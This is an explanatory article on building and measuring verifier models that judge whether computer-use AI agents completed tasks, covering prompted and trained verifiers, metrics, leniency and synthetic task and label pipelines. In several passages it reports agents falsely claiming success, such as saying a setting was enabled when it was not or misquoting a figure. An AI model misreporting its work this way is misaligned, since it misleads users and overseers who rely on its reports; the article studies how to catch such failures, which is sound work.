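# Training dedicated verifier models for AI agents with synthetic tasks and data

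## Agents, trajectories and the ways to check them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools or a computer, for example to browse websites, edit documents, or write and run code. Agents often stop with the job unfinished, and sometimes report success anyway. People who test or train them therefore need a verifier, meaning any system that reads an attempt or its result and decides whether the agent did the task. They can write a checking program for each task, instruct a general-purpose model to check the work (a prompted verifier), or train a model only for checking (a dedicated verifier). Training a dedicated verifier requires tasks, attempts and correct verdicts, and developers now generate much of this material by machine. Task synthesis means generating the tasks, often along with their software environments and checking programs. Data synthesis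 means generating the attempts, labels and verdicts with written reasoning.

Much of the research concerns computer-use agents, which use a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. These agents succeed much less often on long tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark that the research group XLANG Lab released in June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an older set of tasks with a median length of about two minutes. The model fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

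### One task and its record

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the older set, which has 369 tasks for a real Ubuntu desktop. In one task, the user is giving a talk tomorrow and has the slides and a file of speaking notes on the desktop. Some slides already have their notes, and the agent has to add the rest to the presentation's notes section.

At each step the agent receives a screenshot and returns code for an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing a string, and the test system runs that code. In a sensible run, the agent opens the file of remarks, switches to the presentation, types the text into each slide without notes, and saves. It then issues a DONE action, which means only that it has decided to stop.

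A trajectory is the record of an agent's run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T), where a_t is the action at step t and s_t is the screenshot that follows it. The number of steps, T, ranges from a handful for filling in a form to hundreds for a long workflow. Many systems also store the agent's stated reasoning at each step. A verifier is a function V(g, τ) of the goal g and the trajectory. In the simplest case, it returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

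Suppose the last screenshot shows slide 9 with a plausible paragraph under it. The notes pane shows the notes for one slide at a time, and a user can minimise it, as Microsoft's *Add speaker notes to your slides* explains for PowerPoint, so the screenshot doesn't show whether slide 4 has notes. A viewer also can't tell whether the paragraph is the right one, because the planned remarks are in a separate file, or whether the file on disk matches the window and the agent left the user's existing notes alone. The viewer can answer some of these questions from earlier screenshots if the agent visited every slide, and nearly all of them from the saved file.

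### Four ways to check it

The traditional method is an executable checker, a program that inspects files, databases or application state and returns pass or fail. In OSWorld, a checker uses a getter function to fetch the relevant evidence from the machine, here the presentation file, and an evaluator function to compare it with what the task requires. Writing and examining the evaluation took Xie and colleagues about two hours per task. The whole benchmark, with its 134 distinct evaluation functions, took nine students roughly 1,800 hours.

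A checker's verdict can depend on small decisions by its writer. For applications where saving matters, *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop environments with built-in checks, attempts a final save before running the checks. An agent that typed every note but forgot to save could pass under that rule, but it would fail the speaker-notes task in *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), where the success criteria include a saved file. Checkers also reject valid solutions that their writers did not foresee, and accept some invalid ones.

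The larger difficulty is that some requirements are hard to check with a program. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for training computer-use agents, notes that task-specific checkers become hard to write and validate when correctness depends on content, presentation or application-specific state. *OSWorld 2.0* favors executable checks wherever they can be written, but still relies on a model's judgment for 11.53% of the total score.

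A model that reads the record of an agent's work needs no task-specific code and no access to the machine. A developer sends it the instruction and some or all of the trajectory, and asks for a verdict. This is passive verification, and it fails when the decisive evidence never appeared on the screen. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent opens the notification panel and clicks near the switch. The panel closes, the next screenshot shows a bare desktop, and the agent reports that the mode is on. The mode is off, but the screenshots don't show that.

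Rosset and colleagues point out that a model judging a long record has to find the screenshot that matters among dozens if the developer sends them all, and may never see it if the developer sends only the last few. The model must also distinguish an attempt that did what the user asked from one that merely ended in an orderly way. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, tests this ability directly.

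Interactive verification uses a second agent to gather the missing evidence. Cui and colleagues' system, VAGEN, gives a strong general-purpose model the trajectory, a shell, Python and control of the mouse. The NorthCUA evaluator works in a similar way. To check the speaker notes, such an agent could open the saved file and read the notes on every slide. This method requires a capable model and an environment that is still in the state the first agent left it in, and each verdict takes many steps. The second agent can also alter the evidence, or do real damage with a careless shell command.

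A model instructed to direct the checking of an agent's work does not always direct it well, either. Wang and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 directed the checking of a task that requires notes on every slide. One slide without notes is enough to prove failure, but GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the agent doing the inspection kept scrolling without reaching a verdict.

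A dedicated verifier is a model trained to judge an agent's work through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL) or both. SFT trains a model to reproduce example outputs, which are good trajectories for an agent and verification traces (records of the checks, evidence and verdict) for a verifier. In RL, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* why agent builders want both. A model that only imitates makes errors at some rate ε per step. These errors lead it into situations its examples never covered, so over H steps the accumulated error can grow like εH² in the worst case. RL lets the model learn from its own mistakes, but the reward is typically a single 1 or 0 at the end of 50 to 200 steps, and the algorithm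 has to work out from that one number which actions mattered.

Wang and colleagues used SFT and then RL to train a model that decides what to check and when to stop. A second model, which they left unchanged, does the clicking. Given the same slides, the trained model had the second model look for a slide with missing notes, and stopped the check once it had found one.

Training such a verifier requires attempts with known outcomes, and the model can learn any errors in those labels. It may also do worse on software or agents unlike those in its training data. Wang and colleagues took their outcome labels from OSWorld's executable checkers, so their method still depends on the time people spent writing those checkers.

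### What people do with a verdict

Benchmarks are the most visible use of verifiers. An agent's published success rate is the share of its attempts that the verifier accepts, so a verifier that accepts failed attempts inflates the rate.

Developers also use verdicts to filter training data. They let a capable agent attempt many tasks, keep the attempts that pass, and fine-tune another model on those. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes one such pipeline for training computer-use agents. When a task involves changing data on one of its synthetic websites, the pipeline compares the site's database row by row before and after the attempt, and a language model judges whether the agent made the intended change and no others. A separate model rates efficiency from 1 to 5, since a successful attempt full of redundant clicks makes a poor training example.

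In RL the verdict is the reward itself. Here a wrong acceptance teaches the agent to repeat a failure, and a wrong rejection throws away a success, which is expensive when the agent rarely succeeds. The volume is also much larger, because every training attempt needs a verdict. When Cui and colleagues trained an agent on about 6,000 synthetic tasks with 16 attempts at each, that came to roughly 96,000 verdicts. (A verdict can also help at run time, in best-of-N sampling: the agent makes N attempts and the system keeps one that the verifier accepts or scores highest.)

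### Measuring a verifier

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 20 of them succeed, close to the rate on the long tasks above. A hypothetical verifier gives these verdicts:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Attempt failed (80) | 10 | 70 |

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepted, 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 67%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 85 out of 100.

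That 85% accuracy is only five points higher than a verifier would get by rejecting every attempt, which would make it right 80 times out of 100 with a recall of zero. Real methods have done worse than rejecting everything. Cui and colleagues tested an earlier method that shows a model only the task and the final screenshot. The agent being judged succeeded on 22.4% of its attempts according to the benchmark's checkers, so rejecting all of them would have given an accuracy of 77.6%. The method's accuracy was 72.9%. Its F1 of 38.7% gives a much better idea of how it did.

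Agreement is usually calculated the same way as accuracy, but with the reference standard stated explicitly. For example, Wang and colleagues run a verifier four times on each attempt and report how often its verdict matches the executable checker's. Agreement has the same weakness as accuracy when most attempts fail, so Rosset and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if both raters accepted at random at their observed rates, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). For the table, p is 0.85 and c is 0.65, so kappa is 0.57. For the verifier that rejects everything, kappa is 0.

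Precision depends on the agent as well as on the verifier. The verifier in the table accepts 12.5% of failed attempts and rejects 25% of successful ones. Although it accepts failures at a lower rate than it rejects successes, two in five of the attempts it accepts are failures, so its precision is 60%. With the same error rates and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, its precision would be 96%. Precision figures from studies with different agents are therefore hard to compare. A developer who filters training data from a weak agent should expect more failures among the accepted attempts than a precision figure measured on a strong agent would suggest.

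### The proposal

In the "Future Research" appendix of the VAGEN paper, first posted in February 2026, Cui and colleagues suggest training a dedicated verifier on synthetic material. VAGEN itself is a prompted verifier. To improve its "efficiency and resource utilization", they propose either finding better strategies to guide it or "training a dedicated agent model for evaluation", and they name task and data synthesis as methods for doing so. They make the suggestion in one sentence and don't test it. The motive is clear from the number of steps VAGEN takes. On desktop tasks it took about 15 steps per verdict for the agent that they later trained, and at that rate 96,000 verdicts would require well over a million steps by a large commercial model.

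The appendix claims that a dedicated verifier would be cheaper but makes no claim about its accuracy, so cost and reliability need separate tests. A smaller model almost certainly costs less per call, but the total cost includes generating the tasks and attempts, labelling them and training the model, so the verifier saves money only if it gives enough verdicts. To show that it is at least as reliable as a prompted verifier, researchers need to run both on the same attempts and compare their verdicts with labels that neither helped to produce. Preferably, some of those attempts would involve software and agents that were absent from the training data. The two questions are linked, because if a cheap verifier has poor precision, an agent trained on the attempts it accepts will learn from many failed ones.

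## Measurements of general agents prompted to verify

A dedicated verifier has to match the accuracy of prompted verifiers, which ranges from about 50% to about 94% in published results. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the verifier can inspect, which model it runs on, and whose labels count as correct.

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced a framework in which one agent judges the work of another. They tested it on DevAI, a set of 55 small AI programming projects with 365 requirements in total. One project is to write a script that hides text in images, with requirements covering the script, the image resolution and the hidden word. Three open-source coding agents attempted every project. Three human experts then independently judged whether each requirement was met and debated until they agreed. The judging and debate took 86.5 hours in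 total.

The verifier maps the project's files, finds and reads the ones relevant to a requirement, and gives a verdict. Working only from the finished files, it matched the experts' consensus on 84% to 90% of requirements, depending on which coding agent had done the work. A model without these steps matched it on 60% to 84%. Its 84% came from judging an agent that met so few requirements that rejecting nearly everything was usually right. Individual experts averaged 85% to 89%, but these scores are inflated because each expert had helped form the consensus.

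For one of the coding agents, Zhuge and colleagues added the verifier's components one at a time. Asking the model about each requirement gave 65% agreement. Adding the map of the project raised that to 76%, reading files to 82%, and finding the relevant files to 90%. A memory of earlier verdicts made the verifier worse because one wrong verdict led to others, and so did a module that let it plan its own checks, which was unstable.

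### From the last screenshot to the live machine

DevAI's evidence is in files. To check work on a phone or desktop, the verifier may also have to operate the software.

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang et al., 2025) divides that job between two models. GPT-4o turns the user's instruction into an inspection task, such as searching for a file the user wanted deleted. A second agent, which specialises in phone apps, carries out the search and summarises both the original attempt and the search as short claims. GPT-4o then decides whether the claims are consistent. Average accuracy was 93.7% on more than 3,000 attempts from three phone benchmarks.

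The method relies on inspection being easier than the original work. On AndroidLab, one of the benchmarks, the same phone agent succeeded at 65.9% of inspection tasks and 27.5% of ordinary ones. Inspection took about half as many steps, but the agent still failed about a third of the inspection tasks.

Cui and colleagues argue that ProRe relies too heavily on inspection and uses the record of the attempt too little. In their system, VAGEN, a language model first condenses the record, then a separate model does all of the verification. At each step, an agent typically writes what it sees, what it plans and what it is about to do. The summary keeps the observations and actions but omits the plans, because a weak agent's plans contain errors that can mislead the verifier.

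Besides the shell, Python, and mouse and keyboard control, the verifier has a tool that retrieves any earlier screenshot. Its instructions set out three stages:

1. The verifier looks at the final screenshot and the summary, without using any tools. If they settle the matter, it gives a verdict.
2. If they don't, it retrieves earlier screenshots from steps that look relevant.
3. If those are also inconclusive, it examines the machine itself, for instance by reading a file or opening a settings page.

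For a task such as buying a book, the last stage could mean opening the shop's order page. The verifier can take at most 30 steps and reports low, medium or high confidence along with its verdict.

Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with seven other methods on the same OSWorld attempts, and ran all of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself and the much weaker open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The table gives accuracy against human labels for five of the methods.

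| Method | What the verifier can use | Claude's attempts | UI-TARS's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| ProRe | Claims from the record and from inspection | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | Summary, any screenshot, live machine | 92.9% | 93.4% |

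Against OSWorld's own executable checkers, VAGEN's accuracy was only 83.1% and 85.0%, because the checkers reject some attempts that people count as successful.

VAGEN's published precision, recall and accuracy imply two error rates against the human labels. It accepted roughly 11% of Claude's failed attempts and rejected about 5% of its successful ones. For UI-TARS, the rates were roughly 5% and 10%. VAGEN was therefore lenient with the stronger agent and slightly strict with the weaker one. Perhaps a strong agent's failures are harder to spot, or Claude judges its own work too leniently. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

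To find out which tools matter, Cui and colleagues removed them in turn. Human labelling was too expensive to repeat, so they scored these runs against the checkers. By this measure, the full verifier's accuracy on Claude's attempts was 83.1%. It fell to 79.4% without mouse and keyboard control, 80.5% without earlier screenshots, and 82.0% without shell and Python. A version with no access to the live machine scored 78.5%, about five points below the full verifier and not much better than ZeroGUI's 77.2%. Removing the three-stage instructions while keeping every tool lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, so some of the benefit comes from telling the model how to use its tools.

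Two other results favor interactive verification on desktops. When the agents took more steps, FullTrajEval's performance dropped sharply while VAGEN's stayed about the same. The risk that a verifier will spoil the evidence also seems modest. When Cui and colleagues ran several verdicts in a row on the same machine, removing a ban on changing things made VAGEN only slightly worse. On phones, though, VAGEN barely beat ProRe, scoring 1.7 points higher on AndroidWorld for each agent, or two attempts out of 116.

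### Where tools help and where they don't

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested tools on a wider range of work in *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark of 155 tasks and 516 attempts covering web research, files and databases, and office documents from OSWorld. For everything except web research, they replay the agent's actions to rebuild the state it left behind, which the verifier can then inspect. For the office tasks, they picked some long successful attempts and some short failed ones so that a verifier couldn't use length as a clue.

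Tools raised average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains varied widely across tasks. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on Postgres databases. In a smaller test with four more models, tools helped in most cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for judging file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

A better model can help as much as tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5-mini scored with tools at low (72.4) or high (73.8) reasoning effort, but lower than it scored at medium (76.0). More reasoning improves scores less reliably. With tools, GPT-5-mini did worse at high effort than at medium, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with its reasoning mode on (77.1) as with it off (77.3).

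When DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a wrong verdict, it had usually collected evidence first. In six of the seven task categories, its most common error was misreading what a tool returned. In the seventh, it more often drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. One task asked an agent to move every file with duplicate content into a separate folder, and the agent left one copy of each in place. The verifier confirmed this and noted that, on a strict reading, every copy should have been moved, but it accepted the attempt because it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible".

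F1 is a shaky measure here because it does not count correct rejections of failed attempts, so a higher F1 does not necessarily mean that a verifier has become better at catching failures. Around half of the attempts in the benchmark are successful, and the published error rates imply that a verifier that accepted every attempt would have an average F1 of about 67, higher than either model managed without tools. The error rates are more informative. On file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 30% of successful attempts without tools and only 9% with them, but it accepted about half of the failed attempts either way. On Excel tasks, tools cut GPT-5-mini's acceptance of failures from 37% to 9% and also reduced its rejection of successes.

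### The tendency to accept

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied leniency directly, calling it "agreement bias". They showed 14 models and model settings about 1,300 attempts from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that often involve pictures. Each attempt was presented as a sequence of screenshots and actions. Nearly all the models recognised success well and failure badly. GPT-4.1 accepted 90% of the successful attempts but caught only 64% of the failed ones, while GPT-5 caught 78% of the failures. The paper describes failure detection as low as 50%, but some small models did worse, including GPT-4.1 mini at 40%.

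The usual ways of improving a prompt made little difference. On VisualWebArena, a basic prompt caught 44% of failures. Asking the model to reason step by step raised this to 47%, and a majority vote over several answers raised it to 48%. Voting can't help much when wrong answers are about as common as right ones. An earlier method with criteria written for the benchmark reached 53%. Forcing a choice between success and failure, with no option for partial success, lowered detection to 36%. The verifier's written reasoning often justified the agent's mistakes. In one example, the user wanted the cheapest product of a certain kind, and the verifier approved even though the agent put the first search result in the cart without sorting by price or checking out.

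In the proposed remedy, the model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then judges the full attempt using that description. Andrade and colleagues reason that models generally know what should happen but make poor use of this knowledge when reading a plausible attempt. The largest gain was for GPT-4.1 mini, whose failure detection rose from 40% to 65% and accuracy from 60% to 74%. GPT-5's failure detection rose from 78% to 87%, and it accepted almost as many successes as before (85%, down from 86%). GPT-5 is then no longer lenient, since it accepts 13% of failures and rejects 15% of successes. Other models remained somewhat lenient, and several had a larger drop in the share of successes they accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share, for instance, fell from 94% to 88%.

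A VisualWebArena agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary verifier as it worked, and 54% when the verifier used the two-step method.

Andrade and colleagues took their labels from the benchmarks' checkers, so in some cases the models may have been right and the checkers wrong. Checker errors probably explain part of the result on OSWorld, but are unlikely to explain most of it. The models caught even fewer failures on VisualWebArena, where the researchers corrected the checkers and found that they agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a separate set of attempts.

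### A careful reading of the record

The best case for prompting is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research with the company Browserbase. It uses GPT-5.2 to judge attempts at web tasks from their records, without interacting with the environment. About 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, based on four principles, guide the model.

The first is to judge by specific criteria that don't overlap. The model writes these from the task alone, before it sees the attempt, because it otherwise tends to write criteria that suit whatever the agent did. Early versions also added requirements that the user hadn't asked for. When a user wanted a concert listed on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, the criteria included ticket prices and links, so a successful attempt was marked as a failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half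 of their total improvement in agreement with human labels to better criteria.

They also score the process separately from the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but then hits a login wall gets full marks for process but fails on outcome, because the user doesn't get the product.

A related principle is to separate mistakes the agent could have avoided from obstacles it couldn't, and to penalise each mistake only once. One task asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent wrongly picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier took off points for that choice, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

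The last principle is to consider every screenshot without sending them all to the model at once. The model rates each screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones. It also scores the criteria both with and without the screenshots to reveal unsupported claims. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots takes 65 calls to the model.

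To test the system, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench, which contains 246 attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled the other 106, two per attempt. The table compares these labels with the outcome verdicts of the Universal Verifier and two earlier passive verifiers, all running on GPT-5.2.

| | WebVoyager | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
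|---|---|---|---|
| **In-house labels** | | | |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Failures accepted | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Successes rejected | 44% | 57% | 32% |
| **Outside labels** | | | |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Failures accepted | 28% | 26% | 8% |
| Successes rejected | 18% | 29% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design rather than to the model. The table supports this for kappa, but much of the low false-acceptance rate comes from the newer model. With its original model, GPT-4o, WebVoyager's verifier accepted 45% of the failures in the in-house set, and switching to GPT-5.2 alone reduced that to 10%. The switch also increased the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%, and the Universal Verifier's design avoids some of these false rejections.

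The Universal Verifier is strict, whereas most of the models in Andrade and colleagues' study were lenient. Strictness is useful to a developer who is filtering training data. If an agent succeeds on one attempt in five, the error rates on the in-house set imply that 94% of the accepted attempts would be real successes, compared with 68% using the error rates from the outside labels. The gap arises almost entirely because the verifier accepts 1% of failures on the in-house set but 8% according to the outside labels.

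### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their Universal Verifier agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other, because its kappa on the outside labels was 0.58 and the kappa between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. But the 0.58 uses labels that the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The annotators had also labelled each attempt before seeing them, and against those independent labels the verifier's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two annotators working independently. The verifier also rejected 62% of the attempts that people had independently labelled successful.

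The later labels may still be better. Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had approved the used Porsche an agent chose as the cheapest because the agent had set all the right filters, but the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the same search results. If most of the changes were like this, the first labels were wrong and the higher kappa is fairer. But people may also defer to a confident, detailed explanation, and there is no way to tell from the study how often the annotators did. New annotators could settle the question by reviewing the disputed attempts with the relevant screenshots but without the verifier's verdict.

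The in-house labels don't resolve this either. Their kappa of 0.64 is higher, but the lead developer had refined the prompts on the same 140 attempts over 32 experiments and three weeks. Some of the prompts may therefore fit those attempts better than new ones.

### What a trained verifier has to beat

These figures describe particular prompts on particular models and can go out of date quickly. When Rosset and colleagues ran their whole system on GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of failures on the in-house set and had a kappa of 0.53. On GPT-5.2, it accepted none of the failures in that set and had a kappa of 0.68. A dedicated verifier that beats a prompted model could therefore lose to the same prompt on a newer model a year later.

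None of these experiments measures what training would add, since none compares a model before and after training it to verify. It seems that practice on labelled examples could reduce DeepSeek-V3.2's misreadings of tool output, but they could also become rarer as general models improve. Two-step prompting alone raised GPT-5's failure detection by nine points, so if a trained verifier beats only a model given a basic prompt, its lead may come from the weakness of that prompt.

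## Generating tasks and labels, and audits of the labels

The production line for a dedicated verifier's training data usually starts with an environment, such as a desktop or a website with its own database, that software can reset to the same starting state. A model writes a task for it and an executable checker for the task. Several agents attempt the task, the checker inspects the state each one leaves behind, and its verdict becomes the label on that agent's trajectory. To obtain verification traces, a developer can then have a model judge the labelled attempts and keep the traces that reach the known outcome. (Some developers skip the checker and have models label the attempts, as in the OS-Shepherd-100K corpus.)

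Researchers built most of the pipelines below to train agents rather than verifiers. Both need the same tasks and verdicts, but a verifier also needs many failed attempts, especially ones that resemble successes.

### Writing a task together with its checker

A model that invents a task can choose one whose result it also knows how to check. *ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriGen, a task generator that uses three agents. The first reads an application's documentation, explores the application on a disposable copy of a desktop, and writes an instruction, a starting state and a Python checker. The second reviews the instruction and code without running them. The third tries the task on the desktop to test whether the goal is reachable and the checker's verdict is correct. Tasks with problems go back for redrafting. VeriGen produced more than 24,000 tasks, at a cost of about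 $1 per accepted task, and nearly 3,000 of them passed every filter for use in RL.

One generated task is to change the style of all the text in an office document. The checker opens the saved file, collects the style of every piece of text, and passes the attempt if it finds only the requested style. Judging by the published code, an agent that deleted half the text and restyled the rest would also pass.

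In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave a coding agent running GPT-5.2 screenshots of real websites. The agent rebuilt each site with a database and a Python library that can query the data directly. The researchers recreated 149 sites and generated 7,400 tasks. One task is to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first one listed. A generated program runs the same search through the library. If the search works, the task is possible, and the program's output becomes the expected answer. The method is cheap, but a program that implements the instruction incorrectly will approve the task and supply a wrong answer.

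*AgentSynth*, by Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), relies on a prompted verifier rather than executable checkers. A model proposes a simple subtask on an OSWorld desktop, an agent attempts it in at most ten steps, and the verifier judges the screenshots. Another model then proposes a follow-up subtask, and after several rounds a summary of the whole chain becomes one long task. The long task comes with a completed attempt, because the agent has already done each part. When the agent only partly completes a subtask, a model rewrites the description to match what the agent did, so the attempt counts as a success at the rewritten subtask. The verifier is the weak point, because if it wrongly accepts even one subtask, the agent has not actually completed the long task.

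Tasks with generated checkers are also a biased sample, because the generator tends to produce tasks whose results a program can test. A verifier trained only on such tasks would have few training examples that involve judging content and presentation, where developers most need a model's judgment.

### Testing a checker before using it

In *WorkRover*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that generates office tasks across files and applications and runs a series of tests on each new checker. A separate agent first completes each new task, which shows that the task is possible and provides a reference result. From the instructions and the files the agent can see, the system then derives a contract that lists the required outcomes, the edits the agent may make, and the parts of the workspace it must leave alone. The system sets these criteria before reading the reference result,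 because a checker based on one solution may reject all others.

The checker must reject the untouched starting state and a set of results that break the contract, and accept the reference result and valid results that agents reached independently. Once it meets these requirements, the system freezes it and runs a single admission test. If the checker fails, the system discards it without giving feedback, so the generator can't keep adjusting it until it happens to pass.

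Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, rely instead on agreement among verdicts. They generate simulated personal computers whose files, messages and shopping accounts build up over several days of an invented user's life. Six agents attempt each task, three of them with a hint. Each attempt receives three verdicts: one from the checker, one from a language model that reads the record, and one from an agent that inspects the computer's state before and after the attempt. If the three verdicts differ on any attempt, the task goes back for revision.

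Four more conditions apply:

- The checker must fail the starting state.
- At least one of the six attempts must succeed.
- At least one of the three attempts without hints must fail, or the task is too easy.
- The inspecting agent must keep to its verdict when the system tells it that the opposite is true and asks it to look again.

About half of the candidates passed, leaving 341 tasks. To test the conditions, Wang, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time and fine-tuned a small model on attempts at the resulting tasks. With every condition in place, the model averaged 31.9 on four sets of tasks. Without the agreement rule it averaged 22.6, barely above the 22.3 it scored before training, and without the starting-state test it averaged 24.1. The study ran this experiment only on an agent, but bad labels would presumably hurt a verifier at least as much.

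The three verdicts are not fully independent. The model GLM-5.2 both writes the checkers and runs the inspecting agent, and the model that reads the record also sees the checker's results. When the verdicts differ, the generator revises the checker, on average about once per accepted task. This process won't catch a misreading of the task that all three verdicts share. The rule may also discard ambiguous attempts on which competent judges differ, and a verifier needs practice on those.

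### Repairing the environment

Even a perfect checker is of little use if the task is impossible, because every attempt gets the same label. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites for shopping, banking, health care and other uses. They found an average of 12.4 defects per site, and only 48.6% of the tasks had any sequence of actions that met their completion condition. Broken links and bad content were the most common defects, but missing controls and missing workflow steps were the most likely to block a task.

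Fixed rules for finding broken links and invalid data raised the share of feasible tasks only to 53.2%. One pass by GPT-4, looking for every kind of defect, raised it to 70.4%. The full method combines fixed rules with several specialised model checks, first repairs the defects that block others, then rechecks the site. With this method, the share of feasible tasks reached 90.7% within three rounds and 94.8% at the end. People completed 91.4% of the tasks on the repaired sites, compared with 36.9% on the unrepaired sites.

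Repairs can introduce new label errors if they change the task but not the checker. For example, if a task requires a total from a spreadsheet column that doesn't exist, adding the column makes the task possible, but the checker may still expect an old number. To avoid this, WorkRover proposes one fix for each faulty component, which can be the files, the task, the checker, or the software that runs them. It tries the fixes alone and together, up to 16 combinations in total, and keeps the smallest set that works. A higher success rate for agents doesn't count as evidence of a good repair, since a more lenient checker would also raise it. With the same budget, the share of tasks that made it through the pipeline was 6 percentage points higher with this method than with regenerating tasks from scratch.

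### Failures that resemble successes

Using agents of different abilities produces a mix of successes and failures. On 150 of VeriGen's tasks, an 8-billion-parameter open model passed 12.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.6%. Hints help when a task is so hard that agents rarely succeed. They raised the success rate from 21.3% to 45.6% in Wang, Wu and colleagues' pipeline.

Even with a balanced mixture of successes and failures, a verifier can score well just by recognising a neat ending if the successes all end neatly and the failures all stop halfway. Length can also give away the label, which Shi and colleagues guarded against in AJ-Bench. To counter the leniency that Andrade and colleagues found in general-purpose models, the training data needs near-misses, which are attempts that meet most of the requirements but break one.

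The easiest way to make a near-miss is to take a success and damage it. Xie, Xu and colleagues started from attempts that people had confirmed as successful and altered the end state, for example by giving a saved file a slightly wrong name or putting it in a similar-looking folder. *Veritas*, a system for generating checkers by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), includes several more recipes in its evaluation:

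- For customer-service tasks, they take an agent's run and remove its last change to the database.
- For software bugs, they take the correct patch and delete one of the lines it adds.
- For command-line tasks, they stop the reference script early or corrupt one of its output files.

Training data that includes successes altered to be subtly wrong also needs successes with harmless changes, or a verifier may learn that any unusual detail means failure. Xie, Xu and colleagues made harmless variants by resizing windows and opening extra tabs without changing the result. Their prompted verifier accepted 94% of these variants, but it also accepted 12% of the subtly wrong results, which would therefore enter a training set labeled as successes. The same verifier matched human judgment on 88% of a separate sample of 100 ordinary cases.

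A damaged attempt may still succeed, because a patch may work without the deleted line. Zhang, Bai and colleagues therefore ran the benchmark's official checker on each altered attempt and settled disagreements by hand. A change that leaves no trace in the evidence is also a problem. If a developer renames a file after the agent stops but keeps the old screenshots, a passive verifier gets the same record with two opposite labels and has no information to distinguish them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) check the test cases in *VerifierBench* for this fault, and don't allow opposite labels on cases that give a checker identical information.

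Mechanical edits also cover only some of the ways agents nearly succeed. They produce wrong names, missing lines and skipped steps, but they don't easily produce a plausible misreading of the instruction, like the one about duplicate files in AJ-Bench. Real attempts by several agents remain the best source of such misreadings, though someone has to label the attempts correctly.

### Audits of generated labels

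Four of the pipelines compared their verdicts with outside judgments.

| Verdicts audited | Compared with | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers by Lv and colleagues | Experts | 160 attempts | 82.5% |
| Checkers by Chae and colleagues | Graduate students | 30 cases | 76% |
| Prompted verifier by Xie, Xu and colleagues | Human annotators | 100 cases | 88% |
| Checkers by Wang, Wu and colleagues | Majority of model judges | 100 attempts | 95% |

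The 95% figure is the least informative because the judges are models, one of them wrote the checkers, and the tasks had already passed a filter for this kind of agreement. In Chae and colleagues' sample, the students found 90% of the tasks possible but only 76% of the checkers correct. Checkers were most often wrong because resetting a site refilled its database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Running the program again fixes that.

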